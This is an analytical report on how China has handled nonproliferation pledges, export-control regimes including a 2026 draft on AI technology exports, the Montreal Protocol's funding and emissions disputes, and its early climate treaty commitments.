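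China's nuclear sales to Iran were legal because Iran had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, but the United States objected, believing that Iran was using its civil programme to prepare for a bomb. China gave way in stages. It cancelled a research reactor in 1992 and shelved the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors in 1995. In October 1997, just before President Jiang Zemin's summit with Clinton in Washington, Foreign Minister Qian Qichen gave the Americans a confidential letter promising no new nuclear cooperation with Iran once China had finished a small research reactor and a factory for fuel-rod cladding. China also dropped plans for a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

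Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, and the agreement came into use after Congress finished reviewing it in March. The Americans had also asked for tighter controls on nuclear exports in general. China issued regulations in September 1997, joined the Zangger Committee in October and added rules on dual-use nuclear goods the following June.

Enforcement was uneven from the start. In the month Clinton signed, the company that had sold the ring magnets was negotiating to sell Iran hundreds of tons of a chemical used to make uranium hexafluoride. China stopped the sale after the Americans protested, but it had already given Iran a blueprint for the cancelled plant, and Iran later built a plant itself. Chinese officials described the power reactors as "suspended" rather than cancelled, and one implied to Gill and Medeiros that China could resume nuclear exports to Iran, but China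 has never built those reactors.

China made a similar promise in 1997 about selling anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran, which no international agreement prohibited. The CIA found that shipments of the two models the Americans had complained about, the C-801 and C-802, had apparently stopped. In 1999, however, the Washington Times reported a Chinese contract to improve a different Iranian anti-ship missile.

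### Did American pressure work?

Gill and Medeiros conclude that American pressure and inducements worked best on nuclear trade with Iran. Medeiros developed the argument in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), which gives American diplomacy much of the credit for the change in China's export policies since the 1980s. The dates support him, since China issued its nuclear export regulations and made its promise on Iran in the weeks before the 1997 summit. It issued the dual-use nuclear rules 12 days before Clinton and Jiang met in Beijing in 1998, and the missile list two months before Jiang visited President George W. Bush in 2002.

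China's narrow readings of its promises limit this argument more than they refute it. China generally kept its specific promises better than its general ones. It did not build the reactors in Iran, and it apparently stopped sending the two named cruise missiles, but its general 1992 promise to follow the MTCR guidelines did not keep M-11 missiles out of Pakistan. American pressure therefore seems to have worked best when the United States named the product and the buyer, though Chinese companies could then offer the same buyer something else.

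The sale of reactors to Iran might have fallen through anyway. China and Iran disagreed about the price, design and site, and Iran was turning to Russia. But an American official involved in the talks told Gill and Medeiros that the United States and China had discussed a face-saving way for China to withdraw, so the public explanation may have been partly a cover.

China also probably did not want American reactors very much, since it could buy nuclear technology from France, Russia and Canada. Several Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders gave up the Iranian projects mainly to improve relations with Washington. If so, the pledges depended on good relations between the two countries.

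Some of the forbidden exports may have happened without the leadership's approval. Trade reforms had created thousands of new exporting companies, and the Foreign Ministry often learned about arms deals late or not at all. This explanation is more convincing for small traders' exports than for M-11 exports, since China's cabinet directly controlled the 11 organisations sanctioned in 1993.

### Sanctions since 2002

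The United States has continued to sanction Chinese suppliers. By Kan's count, it did so 18 times between 2009 and 2014. Many of the suppliers are now private. One trader, Karl Lee, supplied Iran so often that a congressional committee asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on what support he got from China. In 2014 a State Department official still called China's economy the "primary source of supply" of sensitive goods for Iran's and North Korea's programmes.

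Pakistan and Iran remain the main destinations for China's missile-related exports. In October 2023 the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile programme. In September 2024 it sanctioned a Beijing research institute that it said had helped Pakistan buy equipment for testing large rocket motors. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese and Iranian firms over shipments of sodium perchlorate to Iran. The MTCR controls ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, but not sodium perchlorate, which Iran can use to make it.

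China usually replies that it controls sensitive exports under its own laws and opposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. It has not offered the United States another missile pledge like the one it made in 2000. The sanctions give it little reason to, because they mostly deny small firms American contracts and licences that those firms never had. The United States has also lost its best inducement, because it no longer allows Chinese rockets to launch American satellites.

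## Export-control clubs that admitted China, refused it or remained without it

In its bargains with China, the United States took many of its demands from rules that export-control clubs had written without China. China belongs to the two nuclear clubs, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), but not to the MTCR, the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement.

All five clubs decide by consensus, so a single member can block an applicant or a change to the control list. The clubs have no inspectors, so members mostly rely on information from one another. In several clubs, a government that refuses a sale tells the others, which are then expected to consult it before making the same sale. Members therefore get intelligence and a veto over new rules, neither of which is available to a country that only pledges to adhere.

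### The two nuclear clubs

The Zangger Committee, which China joined in 1997, lists the specialised equipment that NPT members may sell to non-nuclear countries only under safeguards. Like the treaty, it calls for safeguards only on what the seller supplies. Since 1992, the NSG has called for safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities, unless the buyer is one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan does not have such safeguards, so China could join the Zangger Committee without giving up its reactor business there. This probably explains much of the seven-year gap before China joined the NSG.

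Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that China applied to the NSG on 26 January 2004. The group admitted it four months later. The Bush administration publicly supported China's admission but was privately divided. Zaborsky, in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, reports that Under Secretary of State John Bolton and officials at the Defense Department opposed admission because of China's past sales. A member of Congress worried that China would obstruct the group's work, as Russia had on some questions. The State Department replied that it did not expect China to do so.

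China had commercial reasons to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 reactors over ten years, and American officials said nuclear cooperation would depend partly on membership. Westinghouse won a contract for four of the reactors in 2007.

### Chashma

In early May 2004, about three weeks before joining the NSG, China agreed to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma. The group's guidelines exempt agreements that a country made before joining, so they allowed this sale. Zaborsky writes that China's reliance on the exemption angered many members.

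Two more reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, caused a longer dispute when the plans became public around 2010. China said that its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered them too. American officials answered that China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined the NSG and would need an exemption from the group. China completed both reactors by 2017 without an exemption. The Arms Control Association considers the sales contrary to the NSG's guidelines.

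China has since built two much larger reactors near Karachi and started work on Chashma-5, which the two countries agreed on in 2023. All of these are under IAEA safeguards, so China can say it is obeying the NPT. But if an agreement from before 2004 can cover a reactor ordered 19 years later, it can cover any number of them, and the NSG's rule does not limit China's reactor sales to Pakistan.

Pakistan was the only important Chinese customer that the NSG's stricter rule would have affected, because nearly every other country without recognised nuclear-weapon status already accepts full safeguards as a member of the NPT. Joining the NSG therefore changed China's reactor trade less than one might expect from the rule.

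The United States was also in a weak position to object, because in September 2008 it had persuaded the NSG to exempt India, another nuclear-armed country outside the NPT, from the same rule. China had doubts about the exemption but did not block it.

### India's application

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. China argued that members must belong to the NPT, and that the group should agree on a common approach to all countries outside the treaty before considering any one of them. In its 2025 policy paper, China's State Council Information Office still says that strengthening the NPT should be the "goal of and criterion for" the group's work.

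Indian officials saw this as a way of protecting Pakistan. They pointed out that France had taken part in the NSG from the 1970s, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. NPT membership is also only one of the factors the group considers, not a strict condition. China's argument still had some force, because admitting India would have given a country that refuses to join the NPT a vote on the nuclear exports meant to support that treaty. Several other members had similar doubts, but China was the most prominent opponent, and India is still not a member.

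China holds that India must join the NPT before it can join the NSG. That is hard to reconcile with China's reactor sales to Pakistan, which has not joined the NPT either.

### The missile club

China began exploring membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in February 2004. After a second round of talks in June, its Foreign Ministry said the club's chairman had promised "positive consideration", according to Rediff's *China ready to join MTCR to control missile proliferation* (2004). China applied in July, but the 34 members could not agree on whether to admit it when they met in Seoul in October. An American official told Arms Control Today, "They're not there yet" (*Missile Regime Puts Off China*).

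The official said members doubted that China would meet the club's standards on export controls and behaviour. In the weeks before the meeting, the United States had sanctioned eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically over missiles. China's Foreign Ministry called the sanctions "wrong practices" and said that China's laws against proliferation were strict.

The main problem was that members doubted whether China enforced its control lists. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) notes that the club's representatives were largely satisfied with the lists themselves.

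Factors other than enforcement also decided who got in. The same meeting passed over ten other countries, including Slovenia and Romania. Zaborsky writes that the club had loosened its standards as it grew, admitting countries such as Iceland that exported no missiles, until admission depended on political and commercial bargaining. China hoped to launch American satellites again and perhaps to join the International Space Station. The United States was reluctant to allow either, because rocket technology is useful for both satellites and missiles.

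Zaborsky favoured admitting China. He thought membership would make its exports more transparent, and that joint space projects would give Chinese companies something to lose if the United States sanctioned them. But he expected China to interpret the rules as narrowly as possible, and acknowledged that it could obstruct stricter ones. The regime's members did not take up China's application at their next annual meeting, in Madrid in September 2005. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* still describes the application as under review.

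China also lacks the more formal status of "unilateral adherent", which the club gives to a few outsiders such as Kazakhstan and Latvia. The Arms Control Association explains in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that a country must accept the guidelines, the annex and any later changes to them to get this status. China refused to accept such a change in 1993, when it rejected the club's extended guidelines.

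### The two clubs China has not pressed to join

China has never sought to join the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement as actively as it sought to join the MTCR. Despite its objections to the Australia Group, China's own export controls are similar in scope to the group's. NTI notes that, besides the chemical list, they include dual-use goods that could help a biological weapons programme.

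The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, through which the United States and its allies had kept advanced technology from communist countries, including China. Wassenaar's founders left China out, and many members still refuse to sell it weapons. If China joined, it would gain a vote on the group's control lists, but it would also have to tell governments that regard it as a military rival about its major arms deliveries.

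China keeps in contact with all three clubs. It wants them to stick to technical questions and not to interfere with normal trade.

### The United Nations as an alternative

More broadly, China complains that a few rich countries make rules for everyone else. It says all states should be able to help write them, which in practice means moving the discussion to the United Nations. China can count on support there from many developing countries that aren't members of the clubs either.

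In October 2021 China submitted a resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It affirms every state's right to exchange equipment, materials and technology for peaceful purposes, and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Assembly adopted it that year and has since passed further versions, the third in December 2024, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The State Council Information Office says an "overwhelming majority" supported the resolution, but the United States and most of its allies voted against it. The resolution is not binding, and the clubs have kept their export-control lists.

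### China's own export controls

While criticising other countries' restrictions, China was building its own system. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and brought rules on nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and military goods under one statute. A single list of dual-use goods followed in December 2024. The law serves China's "national security and interests", a wider purpose than preventing the spread of weapons. It also lets the government retaliate against countries it thinks are abusing export controls.

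China has used these powers most effectively on rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and wind turbines. It refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of the metals. In October it added five more and claimed control over some foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October measures for a year.

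Other controls have followed the same course. A November 2025 notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定*, suspended until 27 November 2026 part of an earlier order that had stopped sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 5 August 2026 China tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from CISTEC, a Japanese research centre on trade controls, lists the tightening among several countermeasures to American restrictions on Chinese products.

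China can reasonably say that the United States used export controls against it first, particularly on advanced chips. But China imposed its rare-earth controls without any multilateral agreement and relaxed them as part of a trade truce. This makes it harder for China to argue at the United Nations that export controls should not be a political tool.

### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The catalogue predates the Export Control Law and is based on a different statute, the Foreign Trade Law.

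The draft would ban exports of AI technology for writing and altering malicious software. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to the Global Times article *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities and to export designs for certain advanced AI chips.

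The exemptions are broad. China's Ministry of Commerce, answering reporters' questions the same day, gave these rules:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Foreign customers using a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Releasing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
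| Chinese companies running their own computing centres abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed, with easier terms for a company's own cloud |

The ministry said the controls would keep dangerous tools away from hostile groups and help keep AI under human control. It denied aiming them at any country. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted by the Global Times, said the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Security and competition could both be real motives, since a ban on exporting automated malware serves security and restrictions on chip designs also protect China's industry.

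The ministry also promised easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, but did not say how much easier. If the promise leads to real privileges, China will be favouring its partners over other countries, a practice it has long criticised in the export-control clubs.

The public could comment on the proposed controls until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still called them "proposed" on 2 November, and no final list appears to have been published by early December. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster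 said on 22 October that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

### Did refusal weaken China's restraint?

China kept its missile controls after the MTCR refused it membership. It had published its control list two years earlier, and it later gave the controls a stronger legal basis. Chinese companies kept supplying missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, as they had before the refusal. The reactors at Chashma show that China could also sell what it wanted as a member of an export-control club.

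The comparison with the NSG is imperfect. State-owned companies build China's reactors, and the government approves each sale. But some of the missile parts come from small traders who would be hard to police even if China were a member. China has also reportedly sold complete missiles since 2004, including DF-21s to Saudi Arabia in 2007. DF-21s can carry more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km, so as a member China would have had to justify the sale to the other members. But it had sold Saudi Arabia even longer-range missiles in the 1980s, so the refusal to admit China was probably not the reason for the 2007 sale.

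China's loss of influence is easier to see. The MTCR's members added precision ball bearings, which are used in rocket engines, to their control list at the same meeting where they failed to agree on admitting China. China could only decide whether to copy the change. India joined the MTCR in 2016 and later the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. It can now block China's admission to all three, as China has blocked India's admission to the NSG.

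Leaving China out also put the MTCR's members at a disadvantage. For years the United States treated large armed drones as missiles under the club's strictest rules and refused to sell them to several Middle Eastern countries. China sold those countries its own armed drones, some with payloads just under 500 kg. In 2020 the United States loosened its reading of the rules for slower drones, partly because it was losing customers to China.

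## The Montreal Protocol: payments, trade restrictions and compliance

Unlike the export-control clubs, the Montreal Protocol could not have worked for long without China. The protocol protects the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, by limiting the chemicals that destroy it. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and halons, which put out fires. These gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so a large country outside the treaty could cancel out everyone else's cuts. China did not sign in 1987 but joined in June 1991, after richer countries had promised to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying.

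The 1987 protocol required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. A developing country could wait ten years longer if it used less than 0.3 kg per person a year. For China, with 1.1 billion people, this was a generous limit of about 330,000 tonnes a year. But the treaty offered developing countries no money, only a general promise of technical help.

### The dispute in Beijing

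Chinese scientists took up ozone loss before most officials did. In 1984 Tang Xiaoyan of Peking University began studying its effects and how much China might add to it. The research attracted national attention, and Song Jian, who ran the State Science and Technology Commission, sent observers to a UN meeting on ozone in Rome in May 1986.

In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano (2003) found from interviews with the officials involved that the ministries disagreed about joining the protocol. The Ministry of Chemical Industry had only recently built most of its CFC and halon plants and feared having to close them, especially if foreign companies supplied the substitutes. The State Planning Commission thought that China lacked both the money and the technology to switch and that the treaty would slow economic growth.

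Their worries about cost were reasonable. According to Talbot (1992), in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, China had invested in twelve CFC plants to supply its people with refrigerators, which fewer than one family in ten owned. The refrigerant CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound in 1987, and one substitute was expected to cost $3 a pound in 1994. At those prices, replacing 10,000 tonnes a year would cost about $55 million more annually.

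The Ministry of Light Industry wanted China to join the protocol. It supervised the refrigerator makers, who expected to lose foreign customers if China stayed out. The ministry argued that the economy would not suffer much as long as substitutes were available.

In 1987 China's cabinet asked the National Environmental Protection Agency (NEPA) to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of joining. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. This position gave the opponents a way to cover the costs they feared, and it gave the refrigerator makers a way to bring China into the treaty.

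### Article 4: trade with outsiders

The refrigerator makers were worried about Article 4 of the protocol, which restricts trade between parties and countries outside the treaty. As amended in 1990, it set these dates for the original CFCs and halons, according to UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the UN Environment Programme:

| Date | What parties had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Stop buying the chemicals from outsiders |
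| 1 January 1992 | List products containing the chemicals, and later stop buying those products from outsiders |
| 1 January 1993 | Stop selling the chemicals to outsiders |
| 1 January 1994 | Decide whether they could also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them |

A refrigerator with CFCs in its cooling system fell under the product ban. Article 4 also threatened China's imports of CFCs and halons, which may have mattered just as much. According to Zhao and Ortolano, imports supplied 40 percent of the CFCs and 10 percent of the halons China used in 1991. The treaty's members accounted for over 90 percent of world production and consumption in 1990, so if China had stayed out, it would have had few places to buy these chemicals from 1993 onward.

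The article allowed a non-member to keep trading if the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits. But to qualify, China would have had to meet the developed countries' deadlines, without the ten-year delay or any aid.

### China asks for a fund

At a conference in London in March 1989, China's environment commissioner, Liu Ming-Pu, said China would not take part without support. Later that year the treaty's members held their first meeting, in Helsinki. China attended as a non-member and proposed an international fund for protecting the ozone layer. It worked closely with India, which was also expanding its CFC production. Both argued that developed countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of repairing it, while poorer countries had more urgent problems such as hunger and disease.

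China and India could press this argument because their CFC use might grow if they stayed out of the treaty. Talbot cites an estimate that world CFC use would triple if the developing countries outside it came to use as much as developed ones.

The United States was reluctant, and in May 1990 it wanted to help developing countries through the World Bank, using money the bank already had. It changed its position on 15 June, less than two weeks before the decisive meeting in London, after European governments had backed a separate fund. American officials worried that developing countries would later ask for similar payments to deal with global warming, so the agreement includes a provision that the fund does not set a precedent for arrangements on other environmental problems.

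The London meeting also replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, or 2010 for developing countries. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a fund of $160 million for three years, which could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Talbot links the extra $80 million to China and India. Britain promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

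China and India wanted access to technology as well as money. The parties promised to "take every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but companies kept their patents. The London Amendment also says that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this financial and technological aid. If such a country reports that it cannot comply because the aid is inadequate, the parties must meet to consider the problem before they can start non-compliance proceedings against it.

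China's delegate said he would recommend ratification, and a year later China acceded to the protocol as amended in London. UNEP's *Report of the Third Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) shows that only two existing members had ratified the amendment by then. Although China joined the protocol late, it was among the first countries to accept the amended version, which provided funding. The head of UNEP told the meeting that the fund would have to grow to $200 million because of China's accession.

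### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the difference between what a change costs and what a company would have spent anyway. For example, a refrigerator factory might need a new production line. If a line that uses CFCs would cost $5 million and a CFC-free one $7 million, the Fund pays $2 million, minus any savings the new line brings. The Fund can also pay for early plant closures, patents, retraining, research and imported substitutes. It covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

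A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects, and the World Bank and three UN agencies help carry them out. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither the donors nor the recipients can impose terms on the other group.

China has received some of the Fund's largest grants. In July 2011 the committee approved $265 million to help China use fewer hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the weaker ozone-depleting gases that had replaced many CFCs (International Institute of Refrigeration, *China receives 265 million USD from the Multilateral Fund*). In April 2013 it offered up to $385 million more to end China's production of HCFCs for uses the protocol controls. China agreed to dismantle production lines, including some that were idle (UN News, *UN to support China in ending production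 of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*). UNEP (2013) called the project potentially the largest the Fund had approved.

Together the two grants could reach $650 million, about 15 percent of the $4.38 billion that the Fund had authorised for all countries by December 2025 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*). The total for China is higher because the Fund had earlier paid China to phase out CFCs and halons.

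### A worked example of the choice

China's choice can be written as a simple sum. Joining pays if

payments + trade kept + standing gained > cost of compliance.

As an invented example, suppose that giving up CFCs would cost China $100 million, that staying out of the Protocol would cost it $30 million in trade, and that its leaders value the better reputation from joining at $10 million. Without aid, joining brings $40 million in benefits for $100 million in costs, so China stays out. If the Fund pays $70 million, the benefits rise to $110 million and China joins. Any payment above $60 million would be enough, because the trade and reputation benefits cover the rest of the cost.

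The real values are only partly known:

| Term | What is known for 1991 |
|---|---|
| Payments | The Fund was to grow by $40 million for China's accession; later payments were promised, but without a figure |
| Trade kept | Imports supplied 40 percent of China's CFCs; the value of the exports at risk is unknown |
| Standing gained | No money value |
| Cost of compliance | Unknown; India's environment minister said India's could reach $600 million |

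India's minister also complained that its share of the new money was only $40 million, a fifteenth of that possible cost. If China's costs were similar to India's, the first three years of aid alone can't have made joining worthwhile. China was mainly relying on the promise that the Fund would keep paying. It also had time, since its first binding limit did not start until 1999.

Zhao and Ortolano consider the Fund the main reason China joined. The order of events supports this view, since the ministries made aid a condition, the parties agreed to it, and China joined within a year. But the ban on selling CFCs to countries outside the Protocol was due to start 18 months after China joined, and India also joined before the ban began. The trade measures therefore probably affected the timing and made a modest initial payment acceptable, but they had not been enough to bring China in without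 the aid.

China's concern for its reputation is harder to separate from these motives. It could now claim to have won money for all developing countries. In 1994, when the Fund was short of cash, China offered to wait for some of its payments so that other countries could receive theirs. In 1999 it spent about $2.2 million to host the treaty's annual meeting in Beijing. Both gestures cost little compared with the grants China was receiving.

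### Missed targets and the 1999 freeze

China adopted a plan quickly, but its production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising. By March 1993, its cabinet and the Fund's committee had approved the national plan, which set targets for each industry. In 1996, production was 94 percent above China's own target and consumption was 65 percent above. Missing the targets did not break the treaty, because they were voluntary.

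Zhao and Ortolano mainly blame poor administration. NEPA ran the programme from Beijing and left out the local environmental bureaus that normally enforced its rules. Some bureaus suspected that NEPA wanted to keep control of the Fund's money. More than 1,000 small foam makers received nothing from the Fund, and many did not know about the Fund or the limits on CFCs. The government had issued about 30 rules, but most applied only to new factories, and they generally included no penalties.

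The Fund's payments also distorted the figures on ozone-depleting substances. Industrial ministries collected these figures before 1997, and they had a reason to overstate their factories' use because higher use could bring larger grants.

In 1997 NEPA made the local bureaus responsible for inspecting factories, collecting data and monitoring projects. The next year it began to pay for cuts across whole industries instead of one factory at a time. Halon companies bid a price per kilogram to close production lines, and the agency accepted the lowest bids until that year's money ran out. It gave CFC producers quotas that shrank each year and that they could sell to one another.

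With these changes, China met the treaty's freeze on CFCs on time in 1999. It had met the halon freeze in 1998, four years early, and by 1999 its halon production and consumption were about 44 percent below the limit.

The CFC freeze was less demanding than it sounds because the treaty based the limit on China's own average for 1995–97, which was raised by high production and consumption in 1996. Any overstated figures from those years would also have raised the limit. In 1999, CFC production was only slightly below the limit, though consumption was about 17 percent below. Later evidence of compliance is stronger. China officially ended most CFC production in 2007, more than two years before the deadline, and *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds from air measurements that the country's emissions of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, have kept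 falling.

### The delay over methyl bromide

China was slower to accept limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide used on soil and stored crops. The parties added it to the protocol in Copenhagen in 1992 and later set deadlines for developing countries: a freeze in 2002, a 20 percent cut by 2005 and a phase-out by 2015.

NEPA, by then the State Environmental Protection Administration, wanted China to ratify quickly, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly objected. Farmers in richer countries had alternatives for nearly every use, but these often worked only on particular crops and pests, and nobody had tested them enough in Chinese soils and climates.

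The Fund's rules made this harder to solve. The Fund had supported some early research and training in China, but it would not pay for larger trials until China ratified, and China did not want to ratify until it knew the results of those trials. China accepted the Copenhagen Amendment in April 2003, more than ten years after the other parties adopted it. In 1991 the refrigerator makers had pressed for membership because they stood to lose exports, but this time the affected industries wanted to stay out.

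### New CFC-11 after 2012

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, was phased out worldwide in 2010. In 2018 American government scientists reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They inferred from measurements at remote sites that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks could not easily explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making it again. In response, the World Meteorological Organization published a special scientific assessment, *Report on the unexpected emissions of CFC-11* (2021).

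Journalists and environmental campaigners traced some of the CFC-11 to small Chinese foam makers, who used it because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 scientists published an estimate of where the gas had come from, based on wind records and measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from a Japanese island further south. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 percent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or from many other parts of the world, so the source of the rest remained uncertain.

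The Chinese government inspected more than 1,000 companies in 2018, closed illegal workshops and later prosecuted offenders. It also built new testing laboratories and tightened supervision of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. It reported finding far too little illegal production to account for the measured emissions. But by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level, which suggests that the crackdown, the publicity or both had stopped most of the illegal production.

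The rise in CFC-11 looks more like weak enforcement than a government decision to cheat. China had little to gain from helping small foam makers save money, and it risked its reputation and its income from the Fund. But its inspectors had not publicly reported the problem before foreign scientists did. Monitoring stations outside China detected the emissions without anyone needing permission to enter the country, which is seldom possible with weapons.

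### From the 2013 deal to the Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States and others wanted to limit HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. China and India argued that HFCs belonged in the climate negotiations, where developing countries had no binding limits.

China changed its position on 8 June 2013, when President Xi Jinping met President Barack Obama at Sunnylands in California. They agreed to work together, and with other countries, to use the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. The prospect of funding may have influenced China, since the Fund had offered it up to $385 million to phase out HCFCs only weeks earlier. The summit itself may have mattered as well, because it was Xi's first with Obama since becoming president, and both men could present a deal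 on HFCs as a success.

The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. According to Climate Cooperation China's *Kigali Amendment enters into force in China*, China had to freeze its production and use of HFCs in 2024 and must cut them to 90 percent of its baseline in 2029, 70 percent in 2035, 50 percent in 2040 and 20 percent in 2045. The baseline combines HFC use in 2020–22 with an allowance for HCFCs. As with CFCs in the 1990s, China could get a higher limit by producing more in the years before the limit applied. China's emissions of the main HFCs rose from the equivalent of 7.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2005 to 206.4 million in 2022, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China's HFC emissions account for more than 20% of global emissions*.

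In April 2021 Xi told the leaders of France and Germany that China would accept the amendment, and China did so in June, about 16 months before the United States. By contrast, China ratified the chemical weapons treaty on the same day as the United States and still has not ratified the test ban. China had little reason to hurry on the amendment, because the ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not joined does not begin until 2033. Waiting would also have postponed its duty to destroy a by-product called HFC-23.

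### The missing HFC-23

Factories produce HFC-23 when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and the raw material for Teflon. HFC-23 warms the climate 14,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*. Factories can capture and burn it, and foreign buyers of carbon credits once paid many Chinese plants to do so. The Kigali Amendment, which has applied to China since 15 September 2021, requires this "to the extent practicable".

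Measurements at Gosan show that China has not reported all of its emissions or has a source nobody has identified. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) puts emissions from eastern China at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, give or take 700. China had reported 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference has about the same warming effect as 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

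China's plants generated 19,200 tonnes of HFC-23 that year, 79 percent of the reported world total. China reported releasing about 5 percent of this. If the plants caused all the emissions the scientists measured, they released about 29 percent. But the scientists could not tell whether the plants destroyed less than they reported or the extra gas came from somewhere else. They found it worrying that the gap between measured and reported global emissions appeared in 2015, just as a few developing countries began to report destroying or reusing much more HFC-23.

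Emissions from eastern China have fallen since their peak of 8,000 tonnes in 2019. Undark (2023) reported an earlier analysis that put the 2019 figure higher, at nearly 10,420 US tons (about 9,450 tonnes). An official at a centre under China's environment ministry told the magazine that the ministry was looking into the issue.

The excess from eastern China accounts for about 40 percent of the global gap. No comparable measurements exist for India, Russia or the United States, which also make HCFC-22, so China may look worse partly because it has a good monitoring station downwind. Worldwide emissions stayed at about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Governments reported only 1,003 tonnes from making HCFCs and HFCs in 2024. Even with all the other sources it knows of, the panel can explain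 at most 3,500 tonnes.

The parties have responded cautiously. In November 2025 they adopted a decision, published by UNEP, that invites "relevant parties", without naming China, to report more data and examine their own emissions "as appropriate".

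## Climate agreements: from no binding targets to self-set ones

China signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and the Paris Agreement in 2016, each in the year it opened for signature. Unlike with the Montreal Protocol, it did not insist on funding first. Joining early was easy because none of the three treaties set a limit on China's emissions. China now has emissions targets, which it set itself.

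### The 1992 convention

When governments began negotiating in 1991, China strongly opposed targets and wanted a general treaty without specific duties, according to *China's Participation in Global Climate Change Cooperation* (Chmutina, 2010). China stressed scientific uncertainty, national sovereignty, the past emissions of industrialised countries, and the need for new money and technology. It also submitted draft text and helped organise the developing countries into a bloc.

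The bloc won its main point in Article 3.1 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), under which countries should act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All countries share the duty to protect the climate, but richer ones must do and pay more. The reason given in the preamble is that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions.

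The convention applies this principle through lists of countries. Annex I names the industrialised countries, including Russia and much of eastern Europe, which had to adopt policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II names the richer countries in that group, which also had to give developing countries financial help. China is on neither list, so it had only general duties, such as reporting its emissions.

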